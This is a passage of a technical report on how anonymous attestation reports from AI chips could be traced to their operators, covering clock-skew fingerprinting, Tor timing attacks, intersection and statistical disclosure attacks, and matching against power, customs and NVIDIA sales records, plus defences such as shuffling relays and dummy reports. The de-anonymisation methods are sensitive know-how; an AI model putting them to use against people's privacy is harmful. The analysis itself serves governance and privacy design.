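Computers keep time with quartz crystals, and small differences between crystals make each clock run slightly fast or slow. A clock that is 20 parts per million (ppm) fast gains about 1.7 seconds a day. Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, measured this drift from a distance. Most computers can add a timestamp to each packet they send over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. If the timestamps show that T seconds have passed since the first packet, and the observer's clock shows t seconds, the remote clock has gained T − t seconds. Plotted over time, these gains form a band whose slope is the drift. Network delays can only make a packet late, which lowers T − t, so the researchers fitted a line along the band's upper edge to measure the slope.

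The researchers tracked 69 seemingly identical PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. The clock drifts ranged from −5.9 to 49.3 ppm, while the daily estimates for any one machine typically stayed within 0.71 ppm of each other. Only some machines stood out clearly. From two hours of traffic on an internet backbone, the researchers estimated that drift gives an observer at least six bits of information about a machine, enough to sort machines into 64 equally likely groups. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* (2014), however, concludes that the way drifts are distributed in a real network makes precise identification hard or even impossible.

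Six bits would reveal almost nothing about the operator of an AI chip. They would narrow the example's 250,000 servers to about 3,900, and even the smallest site would have about 100 of those. Drift is more useful for linking reports from the same machine, especially in combination with other details. Kohno and colleagues recorded traffic on one backbone link twice, eight days apart, and disguised the addresses in the first recording. They then looked for machines that had been running eight days longer in the second recording, give or take five minutes. They found 4,613 matches, of which 58% were correct. When they also required similar drifts, they found 2,170, of which 88% were correct. The exact boot times in Fleet Intelligence's data would allow the same matching without the five-minute margin.

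A relay such as Tor removes the TCP timestamps, because it ends the sender's connection and opens a new one to the recipient. A timestamp inside the report passes through unchanged. It normally comes from the system clock, which data centres usually correct over the network, so it should show much less drift than the TCP timestamps.

### Finding a hidden server by its temperature

Tor lets people run websites without revealing the server's address. *Hot or Not* (Murdoch, 2006) showed that an attacker could link such a hidden server to its address by making its processor work harder and watching its clock. A busy processor heats the crystal that sets the clock's speed, so the clock runs slightly faster or slower. In the experiment, one computer repeatedly downloaded a 10 MB file from the hidden server through a private Tor network for two hours, stopped for two hours, and then started again.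 A second computer contacted the server directly at its public address and tracked its clock. The temperature changed by only 1 to 1.5 °C, but the clock's speed clearly followed the pattern of downloads.

Murdoch estimated that an attacker could send 2 to 8 bits an hour this way by switching the downloads on and off. A given wrong machine has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching a random pattern of n bits. Murdoch already knew which machine was the hidden server, so the experiment did not search a list of candidates.

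In *An Improved Clock-skew Measurement Technique for Revealing Hidden Services*, Zander and Murdoch (2008) searched for a hidden website's server among the 19 machines in a private Tor network. They measured the hidden server's clock through Tor and the clocks of all 19 candidates directly. Natural temperature changes gave each clock its own pattern, so the researchers didn't need to heat any machine. Web servers state the time in their replies only to the nearest second, but the researchers measured the clocks far more finely by timing requests to arrive just as the server's clock moved on to the next second. The right machine became the best match after 139 minutes, compared with 287 minutes for requests at random times.

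Both experiments used private networks because hidden servers on the public network were too slow and unreliable. In *Revealing tor hidden services by their clock skew*, a message to a Tor mailing list, Murdoch (2006) warned that the attack would be messier in practice and that known attacks would probably work better.

Operators of AI chips are further protected because an attacker has to contact the candidate machines directly, and a sensible operator keeps its training servers behind a firewall. But a neighbouring machine may be easier to reach. Murdoch cites a test in which extra work on one rack-mounted computer warmed the next one by 3 °C. In principle, the clock of a public web server could therefore reveal when an AI server beside it was busy, although nobody seems to have tried this in an AI data centre.

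### How German police found a Tor user

In September 2024, German journalists reported that police had used timing to identify the operator of Boystown, a website for child sexual abuse material. According to heise online's *Boystown investigations*, the investigation files indicate that police traced data through the Tor network by comparing times, and did not exploit a security hole in Tor.

*Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024), the Tor Project's reply, explains how this probably worked. The suspect used Ricochet, a chat program that ran over Tor. Police first found the suspect's guard, or first relay. They could then compare when the guard's users were connected with when the suspect was online. Anyone could check when the suspect was online because Ricochet made its users reachable through a public Tor listing. A German court ordered the network carrier Telefónica to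 find out which of its customers were connecting to the guard. The comparison was quick because the guard had few users.

The Tor Project had only limited information about the case, but its staff believe the attacks took place between 2019 and 2021, and that the suspect's outdated version of Ricochet lacked a protection that makes the guard harder to find. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, saw documents from the case and told the broadcaster DW that the method took a lot of effort and had apparently worked in only a few cases.

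Frontier AI operators are more like the users of that guard than like ordinary Tor users. There are few of them, and outsiders can often find out when a large site is down. They also send reports for years, whereas isabela and pavel point out that people who connect only briefly are less vulnerable to timing analysis.

### Matching pauses in reporting

In an intersection attack, an observer narrows down who sent a series of anonymous messages by comparing their timing with what each possible sender was doing. Suppose the verifier can tell that a stream of reports comes from a single site, but not which of twelve sites it is. The stream stops for six hours one night. The verifier checks which sites had an outage at that time, for example in news reports or power records, and rules out the rest. It does the same for the next pause.

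If each pause matches the records of a fraction q of the wrong sites, and the pauses are independent, the expected number of wrong candidates left after n pauses is

11 · qⁿ

If the sites' outages are also independent of each other, the chance that no wrong candidate is left is (1 − qⁿ)¹¹. With q = 1/4, the numbers fall quickly:

| Pauses observed | Expected wrong candidates | Chance that only the right site is left |
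|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 96% |

Real pauses are often not independent. If a site does maintenance every Tuesday night, the tenth Tuesday reveals little more than the first. If NVIDIA released an urgent patch, most sites might restart in the same few days, and q would be close to 1 for that pause. Unplanned stops, such as a local power cut, are more informative. If half of the wrong sites matched each pause, the verifier would need six pauses to reach 0.17 wrong candidates.

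The verifier must also link a site's reports over the whole period. It can do this if the reports share a network address, if the chips sign with a fixed DAA base, or if the contents include something lasting, such as an error count or an unusual firmware version. Following a single chip would be enough in principle, but a chip may stop reporting because it is broken, so a larger group gives better evidence. If the base changes every day and nothing else links the reports, the verifier can't combine pauses from different days.

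Even then, a verifier would notice if a large site stopped. If every chip reports once a day and A1 is down for a day, the total falls from 2 million to 1.6 million. A verifier that knows the site sizes would suspect A1, although the total would fall by the same amount if B1 and one of the 100,000-chip sites stopped together. It would learn that A1 was probably idle, but not which reports on other days came from A1.

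### Averaging when the records are unreliable

An intersection attack can fail because of one mistake. If the records omit an outage, the verifier may cross off the right site. Averaging over many observations avoids this problem. Danezis (2003), in *Statistical Disclosure Attacks*, worked out the method for a mix that forwards messages in batches of b. One of the senders, Alice, contributes a message to every batch and always writes to one of a few regular contacts. The attacker can't tell which message is hers, but her contacts receive messages unusually often when she is active. For each possible recipient, the attacker calculates

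v = b · O − (b − 1) · u

Here O is the recipient's average share of the messages in these batches, u is the share of other people's messages that the recipient normally gets, and v is the share of Alice's messages that the recipient gets.

Suppose that there are 100 possible recipients, that each batch has ten messages and that Alice has two contacts. Each contact receives 5.9% of the messages on average, and everyone else receives 0.9%. The formula gives 0.5 for each contact and 0 for the others. Danezis also calculated how many batches the attacker has to see:

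t > [m · l · (√((m − 1)/m²) + √((N − 1)(b − 1)/N²))]²

where N is the number of possible recipients, m is the number of contacts, and l is 2 for 95% confidence or 3 for 99%. In this example, 11 batches are enough for 95% and 23 for 99%.

These results are calculations for a simplified mix. Mathewson and Dingledine simulated more realistic conditions in *Practical Traffic Analysis*. The attack still worked when Alice sent varying numbers of messages, when relays delayed messages by varying amounts, and when the attacker could watch only some of the relays. An attacker who watched more than 70% of the relays did almost as well as one who watched all of them. With some combinations of delay and message volume, more than half of the simulated attacks had not succeeded after a million rounds.

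All chip reports go to the same verifier, so an attacker has no recipients to discover. But Mathewson and Dingledine note that any recognisable class of messages can take the place of a recipient. Reports of outdated firmware would be such a class. Suppose the verifier publishes a daily count of these reports. The count is usually about 20,000, but it drops to about 5,000 on days when B2 is down, and outages elsewhere don't affect it. B2 then probably has about 15,000 chips with outdated firmware. A member of the public could work this out without seeing any reports. One wrong date in the outage records would barely change the averages.

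### Restarts and time zones

When a site restarts, the timing of its chips' reports can link them to each other. A chip would probably have to attest whenever it starts up, so a site that comes back after an outage would send a burst of reports. If the two million chips in the example otherwise report once a day at random times, the other eleven sites send about 13,500 reports in ten minutes. If D2 restarts all 50,000 of its chips in those ten minutes, it sends 79% of the reports the verifier receives. The verifier can treat the burst as one group even if the reports share no address or pseudonym, and the size of the burst suggests the size of the site. Burst sizes would be harder to interpret if operators restarted one building at a time.

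The time of day when a stream pauses may indicate its region, because many operators do maintenance at night, when fewer customers are affected. Frequent stops at 18:00 UTC would suggest China, where it is 2 a.m., more than Texas, where it is around midday. Murdoch similarly suggested that the time of the daily temperature peak would indicate a server's longitude, and that national holidays might show up too. Training jobs that run around the clock would give fewer clues than a service whose load rises and falls with the working day.

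### What the defences cost

Rounding the timestamp inside a report is easy, but it doesn't help much if the verifier can record when the report arrives. Rounding to the second did not stop Zander and Murdoch, because they could choose when to request each timestamp. Chips that report only on their own schedule would prevent a verifier from choosing the timing.

The relay could hide the arrival times by collecting all of a day's reports, shuffling them and forwarding them at midnight. The daily total would then hide a burst, as well as a six-hour pause if the chips caught up later that day. Or the relay could hold each report for a random time. Mathewson and Dingledine consider highly variable delays essential, because a message leaving the relay could then have entered it at many different times. Neither method hides a pause that lasts much longer than the delay.

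Delaying reports conflicts with the verifier's wish for recent ones. A chip can prove that a report is recent by signing a new random number from the verifier, as in a delay check, but the relay then has to deliver the report before the number expires. Delay also means the verifier takes longer to notice missing chips. If chips report every 24 hours and the relay may hold each report for another 24, a thief who takes a chip just after it reports has two days before the verifier can be sure a chip is missing.

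A fixed schedule, under which every site sends the same number of reports every hour, hides the working day and the bursts. According to Mathewson and Dingledine, averaging attacks may fail against someone who sends the same number of messages in every round, forever. But a chip without power can't sign a report, so an outage leaves a gap, which is more obvious on a strict schedule than among irregular reports. The operator can't prepare reports in advance to fill the gap, because the chips don't yet have the verifier's next random number.

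The operator's host machines could fill the gap with dummy reports, meaningless messages that look like real reports from outside once encrypted. To hide the size of every site in the example, each site would have to send as many messages as A1, for a total of 4.8 million a day, including 2.8 million dummies. In Mathewson and Dingledine's simulations, dummies slowed the attack but didn't necessarily stop it, and they worked best when combined with variable delays.

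An operator can use dummies to deceive an eavesdropper or the relay, but the verifier should be able to tell them from real reports. Otherwise, an operator could sell 10,000 chips to a smuggler and send dummies in their place. Once the verifier discards the dummies, it sees the same gap as before.

A longer reporting period would protect operators from the verifier too. Suppose each chip has to report once a week, at any time, and the relay forwards the whole week's reports together in random order. A site could be down for several days without lowering the weekly total, as long as each chip reported before or after the outage. The drawback is that a chip could disappear just after reporting on a Monday, and the verifier wouldn't notice until the end of the following week. A delay of up to two weeks may be acceptable for checking that firmware is up to date, but it is long enough to ship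 a stolen chip abroad.

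## Power records: matching reports to a site's electricity use

To match a pause in reports to a site, an observer needs to know when each site stopped working. When a large AI cluster stops, its electricity use almost certainly falls, and others besides its operator measure that use. This way of identifying a sender is plausible, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that matched attestation reports to power data. Researchers have, however, measured how AI work affects power readings, and two public cases indicate how much outsiders can learn about real data centres.

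### Why training shows up on a power meter

During training, tens of thousands of GPUs each do their share of a calculation, then all exchange results before any of them starts the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a GPU can draw close to its full rated power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds. Because all the GPUs switch together, the swings can add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts. In production data from Choukse and colleagues, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

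Larger steps occur when a run starts, fails, restarts or saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's current state). *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E* (Eubanks, 2025), submitted to Missouri's utility regulator, attaches a white paper by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The white paper includes a recording of power demand from a 50 MW block of a 200 MW AI data centre as it began a training run. At its fastest, demand changed by almost half of the block's full power in a quarter of a second. Inference (running a finished model for users) does not cause such rapid ramps.

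Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a single meter for a whole site could detect the rhythm of AI training in the site's power use. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a strong frequency that persists from piece to piece or drifts slowly. It detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings that had no large training run. All the recordings were simulated, because the researchers had no measurements from a real site.

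The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. If a meter averages over τ seconds, a swing that repeats f times a second shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

A meter that averages over one second can't register a swing that repeats exactly once a second, and the detection rate with such a meter fell to 32%. Averaging over 15 minutes would shrink a 100 MW swing that repeats 0.9 times a second to 40 kW at most.

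A power probe on a GPU inside the building gives more detailed data, but few outsiders could attach one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 and used it to distinguish between training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

### Who can see the load

| Who | What they can see | Finest usual detail | Could they date a six-hour stop? |
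|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Each rack and switchboard | About a second | Yes |
| Utility | Each customer's connection | 5 to 15 minutes, or much finer with special recorders | Yes |
| Grid operator | The regional total and some large connections | Sudden drops of hundreds of megawatts | Sometimes, for the largest sites |
| Public | Permits, hearings, connection queues, incident reports, images | Single dates | Only by luck |

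Even the operator's routine power records can be too coarse to show the rhythm of training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Each rack's power supply averages its readings over one second, and Meta logs the result every few seconds. These logs would blur a one-second rhythm but clearly show a failed run. NVIDIA may have similar data from Fleet Intelligence's power readings.

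According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual electricity use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. These intervals are far too long for recognising training, but a six-hour stop would cover at least 24 readings. Eubanks notes that Evergy, a Missouri utility, now requires high-speed monitors at large customers' sites to measure how those customers affect the network. Such monitors may well be fast enough to detect training.

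Grid operators often know less about individual sites. NERC's white paper says few large customers have high-speed recorders, and grid operators have struggled to get information from these customers after incidents. This is likely to change. NERC's draft rules would register computing sites with a connected load of 20 MW or more, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a Power Magazine commentary by an engineer who designs electrical systems for Amazon's data centres. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per GPU, even the smallest sites in the twelve-site example, with 50,000 chips each, would draw about 100 MW.

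Most public records describe plans rather than daily activity. In Missouri, the regulator's staff recommended that Evergy file the projected demand of each new large customer and a map of the equipment that serves it. By April 2025, customers in Texas had asked the grid operator to connect 136 GW of large loads, although the state's record demand was about 85 GW. Some companies apply in several regions before choosing one, so connection queues include many sites that nobody will build. These records can help an observer list the sites that might have sent a report, but they don't show when a site paused.

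### The Virginia load drop of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes all of it to data centres whose equipment had switched them to backup power. Some of the data centres had controls that count voltage dips and typically disconnect the site after three in a minute. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours. Sites with these controls stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand.

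NERC published the time of each dip to the millisecond but did not name the sites, their operators or the state. PJM, the regional grid operator, later placed the event in the area served by Dominion Energy, Virginia's main utility. NERC's investigators spoke to the data centres' owners, so they presumably know which sites' demand dropped.

An observer who assumed that these sites had stopped computing would probably have been wrong about many of them. A facility on backup power keeps computing, as Power Magazine points out. Its AI chips could keep sending reports while the utility's meter read almost zero.

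Training sites may behave differently. NERC's white paper says that AI data centres commonly have no battery backup for their computers and reload the last checkpoint after an interruption, so a fault lasting a fraction of a second could restart thousands of chips. A verifier that received a burst of start-up reports soon after 7 p.m. might guess that they came from northern Virginia, but many sites would remain candidates because the area has the world's largest concentration of data centres. NERC does not say how many of the affected sites had AI chips.

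The sudden surplus of power raised the eastern US grid's frequency to 60.047 Hz, so anyone on that grid with a good enough meter could have noticed the event. If the effect is proportional to the size of the drop in demand, a 400 MW site that stopped abruptly would raise the frequency by only about 0.01 Hz, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

Northern Virginia had a larger event on 22 July 2026, when PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW after another line fault. PJM again published the time and the total but did not name the data centres.

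### The Memphis gas turbines

People knew about xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, but not how much of its equipment was running. Aerial photographs from 9 April 2025 show 35 gas turbines there, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the turbines. Days later, the mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running. SELC then commissioned thermal images, which it dates to 24 April. According to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025), 33 of the 35 turbines were emitting heat.

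The images contradicted the mayor, and taking them required no help from xAI or the utility. But heat shows only that a turbine is running, not how much power it generates. The images also couldn't show how much electricity the site took from the grid, how many chips were on, or whether they were training a model.

The images also captured only a single moment. To confirm a six-hour pause, someone would have to photograph the site during the pause and again before or after it. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used thermal drone footage of turbines that power xAI's second Memphis data centre, so repeat visits are feasible. Watching twelve sites around the clock for months would be much harder, though a state with thermal satellites might be able to do part of this.

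Pollution data are coarser still. SELC cites a study that used NASA data and found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived, but that figure covers a whole period and can't be used to tell what happened on a particular night.

Generating power on site keeps some of a data centre's electricity use out of the utility's records, but creates other evidence. The turbines for xAI's second data centre are in Southaven, Mississippi, where neighbours began to complain about the noise in November 2025. Two months later, xAI applied for a permit to run 41 turbines there. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* gives the combined capacity of the first 27 as nearly 500 MW, so outsiders have a rough upper limit on the power those turbines could supply.

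### Matching a six-hour pause

Suppose a verifier in the twelve-site example receives a steady stream of reports from one unknown site. Each site sends one stream, so all twelve are equally likely at first. The stream then stops for six hours, and outside records show outages that day only at D1 and E3. If the records are complete and accurate, the effective size of the anonymity set falls from 12 to 2. D1 and E3 have different owners, so the operator must be D or E.

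The number of reports would probably identify the site, because D1 has 200,000 chips and E3 has 50,000. Records of the hours of each outage would also identify it, unless both sites were down at the same time.

Real records miss some outages and include others that did not interrupt any reports. Let h be the chance that a site's power records show an outage when its reports pause, and f the chance that they show one when its reports do not pause. If D1 sent the stream, its outage was a correct match (h) and another site's clean record was also correct (1 − f). If the other site sent it, that site's clean record was a miss (1 − h) and D1's outage was a coincidence (f). D1 is therefore more likely than any site with a clean record by a factor of

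h(1 − f) / ((1 − h)f)

The same factor applies to E3. With f = 0.1, the results are:

| Pauses that the records catch (h) | Probability that D1 or E3 sent the stream | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 88% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 64% | 6.8 |

A utility's meter data might be nearly as good as the records in the first row, while news reports could be worse than those in the last. An intersection attack over several pauses could identify the site even from poor records.

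An observer could also compare power data with the reports' contents. Suppose a report shows that a cluster completed 3,240 training steps in the past hour, or 0.9 a second. An observer with a fast meter at every site could look for a power swing at that frequency. Kimpson and colleagues assume that training runs take between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and their program separates frequencies 0.0625 cycles per second apart. It could therefore sort the training sites into about 16 groups, provided that each run kept a steady pace. Omitting the step count from the report would prevent this comparison.

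Kimpson (2026) describes the nearest experiment to such a comparison in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The experiment checked an operator's declared work against the current drawn by one GPU, but did not use attestation reports.

### What blurs the match

Batteries and backup generators cause false matches, as in Virginia, because a site can stop drawing grid power without pausing its reports. On-site turbines can cause them too. If a site switches from the grid to its own turbines, the utility sees demand fall even though the chips are as busy as before.

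Operators can also move computing work from one site to another, as NERC's white paper notes. The first site's power use then falls, but its idle chips may continue to report. If a network fault instead cuts a site off from the verifier while training continues, reports would stop but power use would stay the same, so the power records would not show the pause in reports.

On a shared campus, one meter may cover several companies. If a tenant with a fifth of the chips shuts them down, the campus's electricity use falls by about 20%, but the meter alone can't show which tenant stopped. Colossus 2, which has three users, could have this problem. Separate meters for each building would help only if the tenants used separate buildings.

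Mixed workloads make a power trace harder to interpret. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some inference, such as processing prompts in bulk, may have a rhythm like that of training. They also measured a slow oscillation in an NVIDIA A100 that came from the card's own power management. An observer who took every regular swing for training would therefore wrongly infer training runs at some sites.

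### Smoothing the load

Large swings in power use during training can damage power plants and disturb the grid, so operators already have a reason to smooth them. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Smoothing could also give operators some privacy by hiding the pattern of training in power records.

| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | Software gives GPUs meaningless work while they wait | Under 5% of performance in Microsoft's system, plus wasted energy |
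| Power floor | The GPU keeps its own power above a set level | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with a floor at 90% of rated power |
| Rack storage | Batteries or capacitors charge during dips and discharge during peaks | Extra equipment, but little wasted energy |

Ardestani and colleagues tested dummy computation on a large Meta training cluster. Their software can make a GB200 draw nearly 800 watts, and it reduces this load when real work needs the chip. It eliminated the power swings caused by training and reduced performance by less than 3%.

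Even with the power floor at its maximum of 90% of rated power, the power of NVIDIA's GB200 can still vary by 20% of the rated figure, because short peaks can reach 110%. Rack storage can remove fast swings from the rack's power draw, but a verifier allowed to put a meter between the storage and the chips would still see them.

All three methods work on swings that last seconds or minutes, and do little about a six-hour stop. If the chips have enough power for dummy computation, they can also send reports, so the reports need not pause. If the chips are off, something else has to use the electricity to keep the site's meter reading steady. At 2 kilowatts per chip, D1 would draw about 400 megawatts, which adds up to 2,400 megawatt-hours over six hours. Rack storage designed for swings of a few seconds could not absorb that much.

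An operator could instead ask for rules that keep detailed meter data from the verifier, though a regulator might be able to demand that data anyway. Weekly reporting through a relay that shuffles the reports would be more dependable. The utility would still see the six-hour stop, but the verifier would not receive a stream of reports with a matching gap.

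## Shipment and sales records: matching reports to chip deliveries

Shuffling a week's reports together can hide a six-hour stop, but not the arrival of tens of thousands of new chips. Delivering those chips leaves records with the seller, the carrier and, if the chips cross a border, customs. An observer who sees a new group of chips start reporting can look for an earlier delivery of about the same number of chips of the same model. No published experiment seems to have tried this with attestation reports, but journalists have used customs data to trace AI servers through three countries.

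### What customs records contain

A full customs record lists the shipper, the consignee (the party that receives the goods), a description of the goods, the quantity, the value and the date. Countries differ in how much of this they release. Trade-tracking companies such as ImportGenius compile what they can get and sell access to it. Their data include Indian imports and exports, and US imports by sea.

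The US data come from ships' cargo lists, called manifests. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sells a daily file of manifest data for what it costs to produce. The governing rule, eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, lists 22 fields, including the names and addresses of the shipper and consignee, the estimated arrival date, the weight, the number of pieces, a description of the goods and the container number. The fields do not include the value of the goods.

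An importer can ask CBP to withhold its name and those of its suppliers. It need not show that publication would harm it, but it must renew the request every two years. Requests by email typically took 60 to 90 days to process, according to International Trade Today, so if an importer applied late, records of its first shipments might already have been on sale. CBP has since added an online form.

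The rule marks only six fields for deletion: the names and addresses of the shipper, the consignee and the "notify party", whom the carrier contacts when the cargo arrives. The port, date, weight and description stay in the file. A manifest entry without names resembles an anonymous chip report, because the remaining details may identify the importer. For example, if only one company is building a large AI site near the port, an outsider could guess who ordered 200 tonnes of servers.

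Many AI chips probably never appear in this file, because expensive electronics often travel by air. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012) exempts data on such cargo from disclosure unless CBP receives a specific request. For exports by sea, CBP lets people copy the shipper's name and the destination, but not the foreign buyer's name. The buyer may still appear in the records of another country on the route.

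### From Malaysia to Russia through India

Indian records exposed one such route in 2024. Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) analysed data from ImportGenius and a similar company, NBD, for the Bloomberg investigation *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*. They found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers worth $300 million to Russia between April and August 2024. The importers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC.

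Shreya started in Moscow in 1995 as a medicine distributor. According to Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024), it moved into technology exports in September 2022, at first with partners that the United States later sanctioned. The US and the European Union restrict exports of these servers to Russia, but Shreya's exports were legal in India.

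The servers were easy to trace because the XE9680 is a distinctive model. It can contain NVIDIA or AMD chips, but the specifications available for 998 of the servers showed NVIDIA H100s. Each server holds eight GPUs, so those 998 would have contained almost 8,000 H100s.

The journalists also used the model name to trace shipments back to Malaysia. Shipping documents for at least 834 of the servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin, and Indian import data for March to August showed 1,407 XE9680s arriving from there. These numbers match only roughly, because India imported almost 300 more of the servers from Malaysia than Shreya sent to Russia, and up to 277 of Shreya's servers may have come from elsewhere.

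Dell told Bloomberg that it had stopped selling products in Russia in February 2022 and had a strict compliance programme. NVIDIA and AMD said they worked with partners to ensure sales complied with export controls, and acted on any violations they found. Shreya did not answer repeated requests for comment, and nobody was available to speak to journalists either time they visited its office.

If the chips had been sending anonymous reports, a verifier that saw about 8,000 H100s start up in Russia in the summer of 2024 could have matched them to Shreya's deliveries and the two importers. But the importers were trading companies, and Lin and colleagues do not identify who ended up running the servers. If the reports had not included a location, the verifier would also have had to consider every other delivery of about 8,000 H100s that summer. There were probably many, because the H100 was then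 the most sought-after AI chip.

A later case in Singapore is less clear. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged three people, one of them a Chinese national, with fraud in a case involving servers that "may have contained Nvidia chips". Reuters does not say who later ran the servers. Uncertainty about contents is common in shipping data, because a record that lists only servers does not show which chips are inside. The same article cites a claim by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its AI systems with NVIDIA chips that the US did not allow to be sold to China. That claim names an operator, but Reuters does not connect it to particular shipments.

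### NVIDIA's unnamed customers

NVIDIA's sales records would be far more useful than customs data, but the company keeps them private. Its financial filings include a little of this information, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose the revenue share of any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, though not the customer's name.

Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" accounted for 23% of NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter to July 2025 and "Customer B" for 16%. The top two customers had accounted for 14% and 11% a year earlier, according to Manufacturing Dive. NVIDIA (2026) disclosed in its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 that one customer accounted for 16% of quarterly revenue, or about $15 billion. In the same filing, it reported that three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of its financial year.

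All of these are direct customers, which buy from NVIDIA itself but may not run the chips. The 2025 definition, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2*, lists server makers, distributors and companies that assemble systems. It counts cloud companies as indirect customers, which buy through the direct ones. If a server maker sells to five cloud companies, its share of NVIDIA's revenue reveals little about any one of them. NVIDIA's 2026 definition adds cloud companies and AI developers to the direct customers, so the buyer with 16% could be either an operator or a server maker.

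The letters in the 2025 filing worked as pseudonyms. RCR Wireless reports that A and B also accounted for 20% and 15% of revenue over the half-year. Readers could link A's two figures and work out that it had spent about $7.4 billion in the first quarter and $10.8 billion in the second. The 2026 filing has no letters, and EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) points out that the figures do not establish which of the three half-year customers, if any, accounted for 16% of sales in the second quarter. Dropping the letters had much the same effect as letting a chip choose a random base for each DAA signature, which prevents the signatures from being linked to each other.

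Even so, anyone can narrow down the three half-year customers, because NVIDIA also divides its revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters.

| Headquarters | Revenue, half-year to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | $123.8 billion |
| Taiwan | $39.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $12.4 billion |
| Elsewhere | $2.6 billion |

The smallest of the three customers spent about $23 billion, so none of them can be in the last two rows. Any two of them together spent at least $48 billion, more than the total for Taiwan, so at least two of the three must be American. They could still be server makers such as Dell, so this calculation does not identify an operator.

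The wording of a filing can identify a customer more directly. Manufacturing Dive reports that NVIDIA's 2025 filing attributed a meaningful amount of revenue to an unnamed "AI research and deployment company". OpenAI describes itself with the same phrase, so readers could easily guess the customer's name.

### Purchases that companies announce

Cloud companies often want customers to know that they have the newest chips, so they have little reason to hide buying them. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was shipping to five cloud companies: CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. NVIDIA may also have supplied customers that it did not name, but an anonymous report from a Vera Rubin chip that month would probably have come from one of the five. Among these five, the effective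 number of owners would have been at most 5, and lower if some had received many more chips than others.

Some announcements include quantities and dates. According to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Amazon's cloud division is installing 2 million more GPUs over eight quarters, an average of 250,000 a quarter. An observer who saw a new group of about that many chips in the reports every three months would suspect Amazon first.

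NVIDIA's filing for the quarter to July 2026 names the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI, of a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, and gives its computing load as about 4.25 GW. The campus will use only NVIDIA's computing equipment, with limited exceptions, and the first of its nine data centres should open in the financial year that begins in early 2028. NVIDIA has guaranteed part of OpenAI's payments, and the guarantee grows as each data centre opens. If NVIDIA keeps publishing the amount, readers could use its filings to date each opening to within a quarter. An anonymous signature would do little to hide the operator of chips that started reporting on those dates.

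### Matching a new group of chips to a delivery

To match a group of chips to a delivery, the observer compares the chips' model, their number and the date of their first report with shipment and sales records. If every chip reports once a day, the verifier can count the new chips even when their reports are unlinkable.

Suppose that each operator in the twelve-site example receives one large delivery, and the observer has these records:

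| Operator | Model | Chips | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | 60,000 | 3 March |
| B | New | 40,000 | 4 March |
| C | New | 40,000 | 20 May |
| D | Old | 40,000 | 2 March |
| E | New | 42,000 | 11 February |

On 1 April, 40,000 chips of the new model start reporting, and the observer knows that they belong to one operator. All five operators are equally likely at first. The chip model rules out D, and the date rules out C, whose chips have not arrived yet. A is ruled out because it received far too many chips. E received slightly too many, but it might have kept some as spares, so B and E remain and the effective size of the anonymity set is 2.

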